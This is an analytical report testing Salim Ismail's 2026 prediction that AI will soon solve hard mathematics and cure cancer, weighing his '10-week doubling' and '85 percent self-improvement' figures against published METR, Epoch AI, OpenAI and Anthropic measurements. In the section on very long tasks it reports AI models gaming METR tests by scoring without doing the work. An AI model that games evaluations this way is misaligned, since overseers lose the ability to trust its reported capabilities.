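# Salim Ismail's prediction that AI will soon solve all mathematics and cure cancer

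## What Ismail predicted and how his argument runs

Salim Ismail is an Indian-born Canadian entrepreneur, author and speaker on technology. In Singapore in October 2026, he predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon solve all the hard problems of mathematics, that breakthroughs in physics and biology would follow, and that cancer would become curable as a result.

Two figures attributed to him support the forecast. The first is that AI capability doubles every 10 weeks. The second is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that are in turn better at building their successors, is about 85 percent complete.

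### The conference

DBS, a Singaporean bank, held its first Asia Future Forward Conference on 12 October 2026 at the Suntec convention centre. About 700 of the bank's corporate and wealth-management clients attended, including senior business leaders, entrepreneurs and investors, according to 金融界's *AI重塑全球格局，首届星展亚洲前瞻峰会2026在新加坡举办* (2026).

The summit's theme was "Intentional AI". Lee (2026), in *Discussing the future of AI in Singapore and Asia*, explained this as the belief that AI's impact depends less on the technology than on the purpose people use it for. Most of the speakers led large companies. 鉅亨網's *首屆星展亞洲峰會明登場聚焦AI TikTok周受資、Intel陳立武等重量級領袖對談*, published the evening before the summit, listed the chief executives of TikTok, Intel, Broadcom and the investment firm Franklin Templeton, along with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong.

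Ismail's message partly overlapped with that of the conference's host, DBS. Its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told the conference that technology was accelerating faster than at any time in history and that specialised AI could even solve problems that mathematicians had long been unable to solve. She added that companies would have to rethink their workflows thoroughly to benefit, as 吳 (2026) reported in *星展峰會談未來變局 陳淑珊：AI崛起與地緣政治重塑亞洲*. Tan did not extend her claim to all of mathematics or to curing cancer.

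*S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Wong sketched a slower scenario, in which Singapore deploys AI at scale over a decade or so, leaving time for workers to retrain. Wong was talking about the spread of AI through an economy and Ismail about scientific discovery. The two views can both be right, because a discovery made quickly can still take years to reach workplaces or hospitals.

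### What Ismail said

The main source for Ismail's words is in Chinese. 李 (2026), in *AI專家稱人工智能將解數學難題並治癌*, covered the prediction for the Hong Kong news site METROHK on the evening of 12 October. The headline translates roughly as "AI expert says AI will solve hard maths problems and cure cancer". In paraphrase, the summary beneath it attributes the following to Ismail:

- AI will crack all hard mathematical problems within a short time.
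- This will bring about breakthroughs in physics and biology, and even make cancer curable.
- At present 95 percent of AI projects fail because they carry on with old thinking.
- Asia should seize the opportunity to reform its institutions.

In the Chinese wording of Ismail's forecast, AI will crack 數學難題, which means hard or puzzling problems in mathematics. This commits him to less than "all of mathematics", the form in which the prediction is easiest to repeat. A collection of hard problems might run out even though mathematics as a whole keeps producing new questions.

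In the summary, cancer also becomes curable, which is a weaker claim than cancer being gone. A disease is curable once an effective treatment exists, but patients still have to wait for doctors to test it, regulators to approve it, and someone to make and deliver it. The headline is blunter, since its verb can mean either "treat" or "cure" and it doesn't distinguish a possible cure from an available one.

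The timing is also vague. "Within a short time" could mean two years or ten, which would call for very different evidence, and a supporter can respond to almost any delay by saying that the short time has not yet passed. The summary also gives no indication of how quickly physics and biology would follow mathematics, or by what route.

The two numerical claims have less support than the rest. Neither the 10-week doubling nor the 85 percent figure appears in 李's summary, or in the accounts by Devaraj and 吳, which cover other speakers. Neither number comes with a unit, method or source. Without Ismail's exact words, it is hard to know what he thought was doubling or what would count as 100 percent of self-improvement. Both figures are best treated as claims attributed to him, to be judged against other people's published measurements.

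A smaller uncertainty is which conference Ismail spoke at. 李's summary does not name it, and Ismail is not among the speakers in 鉅亨網's preview. His company is also missing from the list of speakers' positions in DBS's *Navigating Asia's Momentum*, the bank's web page for the event. That absence is weak evidence that he did not speak there, because the list is plainly incomplete. It also omits Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, whom DBS (2026) put among the headline names in its press release of 2 October. The date and the appeal to Asia in the METROHK summary both fit the DBS event.

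### Ismail's career and business

Ismail, whom METROHK's headline calls an AI expert, has worked in software, start-ups and business advice rather than in AI research, mathematics or medicine. He was born in Hyderabad in 1965, moved to Toronto at 10 and later studied at the University of Waterloo. He worked as a software architect and consultant, then co-founded several technology companies. In 2007 Yahoo appointed him to run Brickhouse, its internal incubator for new products. In 2010 Google bought Ångströ, which he had also co-founded.

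Ismail is better known as the founding executive director of Singularity University, an educational venture that started on a NASA campus in California and taught the effects of fast-moving technologies. He worked there for two years with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil. In 2017 he joined the board of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for technical breakthroughs. Long before current AI systems existed, people in these circles believed that technologies improve exponentially and that most people underestimate the consequences.

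Ismail applied the idea to management. He is the lead author of *Exponential Organizations* (2014), written with Mike Malone and Yuri van Geest. They claim that new organisations are ten times better, faster and cheaper than established ones, and explain this by arguing that growth depends on how a company organises its efforts. Ismail founded ExO Works in 2016 and chairs OpenExO. The business around the book includes an online platform, consulting teams, educational programmes and tools, all meant to help organisations reorganise in this way.

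A company director who believes the Singapore talk's claims, that AI is about to transform science and that almost every firm is handling it with outdated thinking, has a reason to pay for help with reorganising. Ismail's commercial interest does not make his forecast false, and people who sell advice about technology are sometimes early to see where it is going. But his reputation is not evidence about mathematics or oncology, so the forecast has to be checked against other people's work.

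### The claim that 95 percent of AI projects fail

The 95 percent figure probably comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report that drew wide attention in August 2025. *More CEO-AI News* (2025), a page of short notices on a Hong Kong technology site, summarised the report's central finding. According to that page, companies worldwide had invested US$30 billion to US$40 billion in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), and 95 percent of organisations had received no return. The number and subject closely match Ismail's claim, although 李's summary gives no source for it.

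If that is the origin, the claim had changed by the time Ismail made it in Singapore. The MIT figure counts organisations, and Ismail's counts projects. The failure rate by project can be higher or lower than the rate by organisation. If 100 organisations run ten projects each, and 95 get nothing from any project while five get a return from just one, the failure rate is 95 percent by organisation and 99.5 percent by project. But an organisation may have several projects that work well and still earn nothing overall because the rest cost too much, in which case the failure rate by project would be lower.

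The notice also does not identify what caused the financial result described as "no return". The cause may be old thinking, as Ismail holds, but it could also be weak tools, poor data, a badly chosen task or too little time for the investment to pay off. Telling these causes apart would require comparing firms that reorganised their work around AI with similar firms that did not.

The 95 percent failure rate also raises another problem for Ismail's argument. About 60 weeks passed between the notice and the conference. If AI capability doubles every 10 weeks, it doubled six times in that period, and the systems behind the figure had one sixty-fourth of the capability available when he spoke. A failure rate that old could hardly describe "present" projects, unless the quality of the AI has little effect on whether projects succeed. Ismail could accept that, since he blames the organisations.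 But he would then have to concede that very large gains in capability can leave practical results almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a speech that moves from better AI to a cure for cancer.

His practical advice was less unusual than his forecast. On the same day, Tan similarly argued that firms must redesign how they work, as the title of AsiaOne's *'AI lipstick' won't work* (2026) indicates. She also told Bloomberg that financial markets were reassessing the risks of investing in AI, so there were doubts about returns at the time. DBS presented itself as a success. According to the bank's figures, reported by 鉅亨網, it had deployed more than 2,000 AI models in over 430 uses by 2025, and data analysis and AI had created about S$1 billion of economic value that year. That total covers more than generative AI, so it does not contradict the MIT finding. It is consistent with the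 view that organisation matters, because DBS had been building its data and machine-learning capacity for over a decade.

### The argument in numbered steps

Ismail's forecast can be set out as five premises. The last three follow the order of 李's summary, in which mathematics leads to physics and biology, and then to cancer. This report reconstructs the argument by using the two figures as grounds for the whole forecast, since the summary does not show how Ismail connected them to the rest.

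1. AI capability is growing very fast, doubling every 10 weeks.
2. Recursive self-improvement is nearly complete, at about 85 percent, so AI will soon drive its own progress.
3. AI will therefore solve all hard mathematical problems within a short time.
4. Solved mathematics will bring breakthroughs in physics and biology.
5. Those breakthroughs will make cancer curable.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the present, so measurement could in principle settle them. Premise 1 needs a quantity that can meaningfully double, and premise 2 needs a definition of finished self-improvement against which to measure 85 percent. The two premises are also in slight tension. A fixed doubling time means steady exponential growth, but AI that improves its own successors might shorten the doubling time. If premise 2 is right, the 10-week figure should soon be out of date.

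The step to premise 3 assumes that growth in general capability extends to all of mathematics. AI could solve a great many famous problems and premise 3 would still be false if some questions stayed out of reach or had no answer of the required kind.

Premise 4 depends on what is holding the sciences back. Solving mathematics would lead to a great deal of progress if physicists and biologists mainly lack mathematics, but it would help only in some areas if they mainly lack observations and experiments. Premise 5 has a more specific version of the same difficulty, because researchers could know how a tumour grows and still not have a treatment that works safely in people.

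A listener could find each of the five premises likely and still have reason to doubt the argument as a whole, because it depends on all of them being true. For illustration, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

The calculation applies only to Ismail's route to a cure for cancer. Human researchers could keep improving AI without recursive self-improvement, and AI could help biologists directly, by designing molecules or analysing patient data, while large parts of mathematics stayed unsolved. If premise 2 or 3 failed, Ismail would lose his stated reason for expecting a cure soon, but those other routes would remain open.

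## What it means for AI to double every 10 weeks

Ismail claims that AI capability doubles every 10 weeks but doesn't specify what quantity is doubling. A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. It makes sense only for something people can measure from a true zero, such as money, weight or computing power, and general capability can't be measured that way.

News reports often confuse doubling on one measure with becoming twice as good. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and it covered only the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. An AI that manages two-hour tasks where its predecessor managed one-hour tasks has doubled on that measure. It may be many times more useful than its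 predecessor to a company whose jobs all take two hours, but no more useful to a novelist.

### Why capability has no natural unit

Researchers usually compare AI models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. The score is often a percentage, which cannot keep doubling. A model that scores 60 percent cannot double its score even once. Models also approach the maximum score quickly. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the speakers estimate that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two.

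Counting errors instead of successes only partly helps. A model that improves from 90 to 95 percent accuracy has halved its errors, and it halves them again at 97.5 percent. But going from 50 to 75 percent also halves them, and nobody knows whether these steps represent equal progress.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. To say how fast AI is improving, people need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks can rank two models, but the gap between their scores may not reflect how much they differ in ability. The paper gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and later gains would matter much less.

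Lewis asks for a scale with equal steps, but a claim about doubling also needs a zero that means none of the thing being measured. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles by merging many benchmarks into one scale, has no true zero either. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia. That looks like a 43 percent increase. If Epoch AI had placed the zero 100 points higher, the two models would still be 52 points apart, but they would score 22 and 74, and the later one would look more than three times as capable.

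Progress on this index is therefore measured in points per year. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The November record was five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

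A record score on the index does not guarantee that a model will do office work well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### The arithmetic of doubling

For a quantity that can double, the conversion from doubling time to yearly growth is short:

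growth per year = 2^(52/d)

Here d is the doubling time in weeks. With d = 10, a year contains 5.2 doublings, so a quantity grows about 37-fold, which is 2 to the power of 5.2. The formula can also be used to find the doubling time from yearly growth. A quantity that grows 13-fold in a year doubles about 3.7 times, because 2 to the power of 3.7 is about 13, so each doubling takes about 14 weeks.

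| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 37-fold | 1,350-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |

If two quantities start equal, one that doubles every ten weeks will be about 21 times as large after two years as one that doubles every four months. After six months the gap is only about twofold, so the two rates are hard to tell apart over a short period if the measurements are rough.

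### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's measure, the time horizon, has a true zero because it is a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

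METR then has each AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The time horizon, h, is the task length t at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and b controls how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, the model would succeed on 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20 percent of tasks four times as long.

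The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the AI works alone. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without prior context, like a new contractor, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

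*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then seemed to pick up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months, with a 95 percent error range of 107 to 161 days. Starting the fit in 2024 instead gave 89 days, just under 13 weeks, with no error range.

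Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period since 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. Even the fast end of that range is about 15 weeks, so METR's main trend does not support a doubling every 10 weeks.

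### The trouble with very long tasks

The newest models are hard to measure because METR's test has few tasks difficult enough for them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

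Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* attributes the high upper end to the shortage of long tasks. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks available, the results provide little evidence of how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail.

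Cheating is another source of error, and it inflates the results on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the AI had found a way to score well without doing the work.

The trend holds up better than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler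 could not rule out that METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, which would cause an error of the second kind.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A short doubling time measured while models progressed through that easier range would overstate how quickly they could keep improving.

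METR responded to the shortage in November by publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

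### Other quantities that double

A shorter doubling time comes from a test of how well AI plans experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts were recruited to work under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

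The paper's main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. The range for the recent figure is 1.7 to 5.0 months, or roughly 7 to 22 weeks, which includes 10 weeks.

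For the same attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the models' final results with the expert's, regardless of how much computing the models used. By that measure, performance doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the computing that models needed to reach a given result was falling quickly, while the best result they could reach improved far more slowly. Someone could quote either doubling time as the speed at which AI was improving at research.

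AI costs are falling at a similar rate to the faster of these. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 14 weeks. Cheaper AI lets people run more attempts or more copies at once, which can solve some problems. But the estimate is about the price of abilities that AI already has, and most of the hard problems in Ismail's forecast require new ones.

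Computing power grows more slowly than a doubling every 10 weeks. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing used to train notable AI systems has historically doubled faster, about every six months, according to Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*.

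Developers also learn to train equally good models with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, in which the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. These gains multiply the growth in computing, so the doublings can be added. Two doublings a year from more computing and 1.5 to two from better methods make 3.5 to four a year, or one every 13 to 15 weeks. The sum is rough, because the estimates cover different periods and the contribution of better methods is hard to isolate.

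The speed at which people work with AI can also double. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The two models are about four months apart. If people's speed had doubled every 10 weeks over that period, they would have worked about 3.3 times as fast.

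### Where a figure of 10 weeks could come from

With everything converted to weeks, the published trends look like this:

| Quantity | Doubling time (weeks) | Error range (weeks) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final research result compared with an expert's | 63 | 36–130 | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Chip computing power sold, since 2024 | 39 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 28 | 23–32 | METR |
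| Time horizon, since 2023 | 19 | 15–23 | METR |
| Cost efficiency at a given score | 14 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon, since 2024 | 13 | not given | METR |
| Experimental efficiency, since December 2025 | 13 | 7–22 | Jaffe and Sherburn |

None of these trends has a central estimate of 10 weeks, though single jumps and selected examples come close, and some are faster. One faster example is Epoch AI's own illustration of falling costs. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or a halving about every eight weeks, but it covers only one score on one test.

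Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another example. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, so the speed-up doubled about every 12 weeks. Again, this is one task, with a fixed goal and immediate feedback.

Cotra's figures are the closest match to a 10-week doubling on METR's own measure. The time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Those estimates imply a doubling in under nine weeks, but the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exactly right, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to about two and a half years.

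A stronger case rests on evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's finding, based on scores on the capabilities index, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months and its growth then became twice as fast, it would now double in a little under nine weeks. A speed-up of 1.7 times would give a doubling time of about 10 weeks, which matches Ismail's figure.

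METR released that assessment on 5 November, more than three weeks after the Singapore conference, so Ismail could not have relied on it. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public graph and found that the slope depended on which models were included. One version, with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, fit the data quite well. By the same conversion, that slope means a doubling about every 11 weeks.

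The claim that AI capability doubles every 10 weeks is defensible in a much narrower form. Since late 2025, the length of the tasks that AI can complete may have been doubling about every 10 weeks in fields where a computer can check the answer. Even this narrower claim depends on an acceleration that researchers have measured only roughly.

### Whether a fast stretch can be extended

A trend estimated over a short period is unreliable because a single error can change it so much. Suppose METR's figure for the latest model is double the true value. Over a 10-week period with one apparent doubling, that error would account for all the growth. Over two years with six apparent doublings, five would remain, and the estimated doubling time would rise only from 17 weeks to 21.

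Earlier estimates shifted in this way. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR's estimate for the period since the start of 2024 was 89 days, based on a new task set and a different list of models.

Choosing the fastest period after seeing the data also exaggerates the growth rate. There are many benchmarks, prices and start dates to choose from, so someone looking for a 10-week doubling will probably find one even if nothing grows that fast for long.

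The acceleration since 2024 still seems to be real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. However, several curves fitted the data almost equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

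*METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up to developers spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That spending started small, so it could multiply quickly without adding much to total costs. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so the post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. The slower growth in chip sales since 2023 also suggests a slowdown.

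Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, instead forecast that better AI will keep speeding up its own development. They accept METR's estimate that AI itself causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, the doubling time in 2027 could be even shorter than 10 weeks. Anthropic also reports that it has not yet seen its curves bend, but acknowledges that they may turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential at first and don't reveal early on when they will flatten.

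Even a trend that continues on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. The projection for 1 September 2026 was tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. The figure from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and from June to October it grew much more slowly than projected. Naam discusses the objection that nobody could have completed some of the tasks as given. Such tasks may explain some of the gap, but they would explain the slow growth only if they were becoming more common.

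Research results are also mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including data compression, chess software and matrix multiplication. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to records in two. The pace of discovery had changed much more visibly in software vulnerabilities and new mathematics.

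The difference between the two rates should become clear over the next year. In two years, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about eight working years if it doubled every 10 weeks, or about 19 working weeks if it doubled every four months. To check either rate, METR would need many tasks of that length and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them. Paying experts to spend months or years on each task would be slow and expensive, and at the 10-week pace the models would have improved further before the experts finished.

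## How near AI is to improving itself

Ismail's second figure is that recursive self-improvement is about 85 percent complete. The idea of machines improving themselves goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it "could design even better machines". Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

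People use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a broad and a narrow sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to any case in which AI helps build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic applies it only to a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and acknowledges that no such system exists yet.

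Recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense has already begun and has no end point, so progress toward it can't be measured as a percentage. Ismail's 85 percent could only refer to the narrow sense, which does have an end point.

### From research tool to closed loop

AI can take part in AI research to three degrees:

- Researchers use AI as a tool. They plan and run the project, and AI supplies pieces of it, such as short stretches of code.
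- AI does most research tasks. People choose the problems, judge the results and step in when the work goes wrong.
- AI closes the loop. It chooses the problems, runs the experiments and trains its successor, with no human involved.

The leading companies now hand many whole tasks to AI, but none has AI that improves itself without people. As long as people choose the problems and check the results, the pace of research depends partly on how fast they can do so. Ismail's argument relies on AI driving its own progress, which would happen fully only if AI took over those jobs too.

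OpenAI's published target also falls short of that. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision.

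### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The most direct figures on the share of AI research that AI does without human help come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers had given to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of these tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March.

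The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training for faults, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may not delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate across all research work could be lower. The rise since March is also hard to interpret. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would explain part of the rise. They may also have started delegating harder tasks, in which case the agents improved by more than the percentages show.

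Longer tasks still need substantial human help. According to OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

Even so, use of the agents has grown quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. The heaviest users use as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

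Anthropic's evidence is mostly about code. In May 2026 its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the work.

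Anthropic also tested whether Claude could run a research project on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

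### What 85 percent could count

Ismail's figure of 85 percent best matches the share of code written by AI. At Anthropic, the measured share is above 80 percent, and the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Someone who had heard both numbers could reasonably settle on 85. But writing code is only one part of building an AI model, and it is the most automated part.

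If 85 percent means the share of tasks completed, it would be too high for most of the work that OpenAI describes. Even at that rate, AI would be well short of running research alone. If a project needs ten tasks in a row and an agent has an 85 percent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all ten without help is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent. At 46 percent per task, the chance is about one in 2,400. Real agents would do better than this, but only where they can recognise a failure and try again.

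A third possibility is labour saved. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Fourfold output would mean 75 percent less labour for each piece of work. A saving of 85 percent would require 6.7 times the output.

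Counting working hours gives a similar number for a different reason. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, so agents did about 76 percent of the combined hours. The share would reach 85 percent at 5.7 agent days per human day, which OpenAI may have passed since. But an agent hour may be worth much more or much less than a human hour, and a company could raise the share by running more agents on low-value experiments.

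The figure could also mean stages passed. Anthropic divides the history of its own work into five periods: building the first Claude, chatbots, coding agents, autonomous agents, and closing the loop. It places itself in the fourth, so it is 80 percent of the way by a simple count. That count treats the periods as equal steps, although Anthropic gives the date of the last one only as "20XX?".

Eighty-five percent is believable as a share of code, and perhaps of hours worked. Neither share measures how close AI is to improving itself without people, because AI could write all of a company's code while people still made every important decision.

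### Why 85 percent automation is not 85 percent of the effect

Suppose, generously, that AI really had taken over 85 percent of research work. The effect on the pace of research would still depend on the other 15 percent. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part.

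If AI takes over 85 days of a project that used to need 100 days of human work, people still have 15 days of work to do. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project takes 15 days, so the speed-up is at most 100/15, or about 6.7-fold. If AI works ten times faster than people, its part takes 8.5 days and the project takes 23.5, a speed-up of about 4.3-fold. If AI did all the work at that speed, the project would take 10 days.

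| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 85% | 4.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |
| 100% | 10-fold | no limit |

Much of the potential gain therefore comes from the last few percent. Going from 85 to 95 percent triples the maximum speed-up.

The share in the formula is a share of time, not of code. If researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.7 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work had taken half of people's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now use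 code more freely, for example to try more ideas, without finding good ones any more often. Kwa presents this as a personal view, and others at METR disagree.

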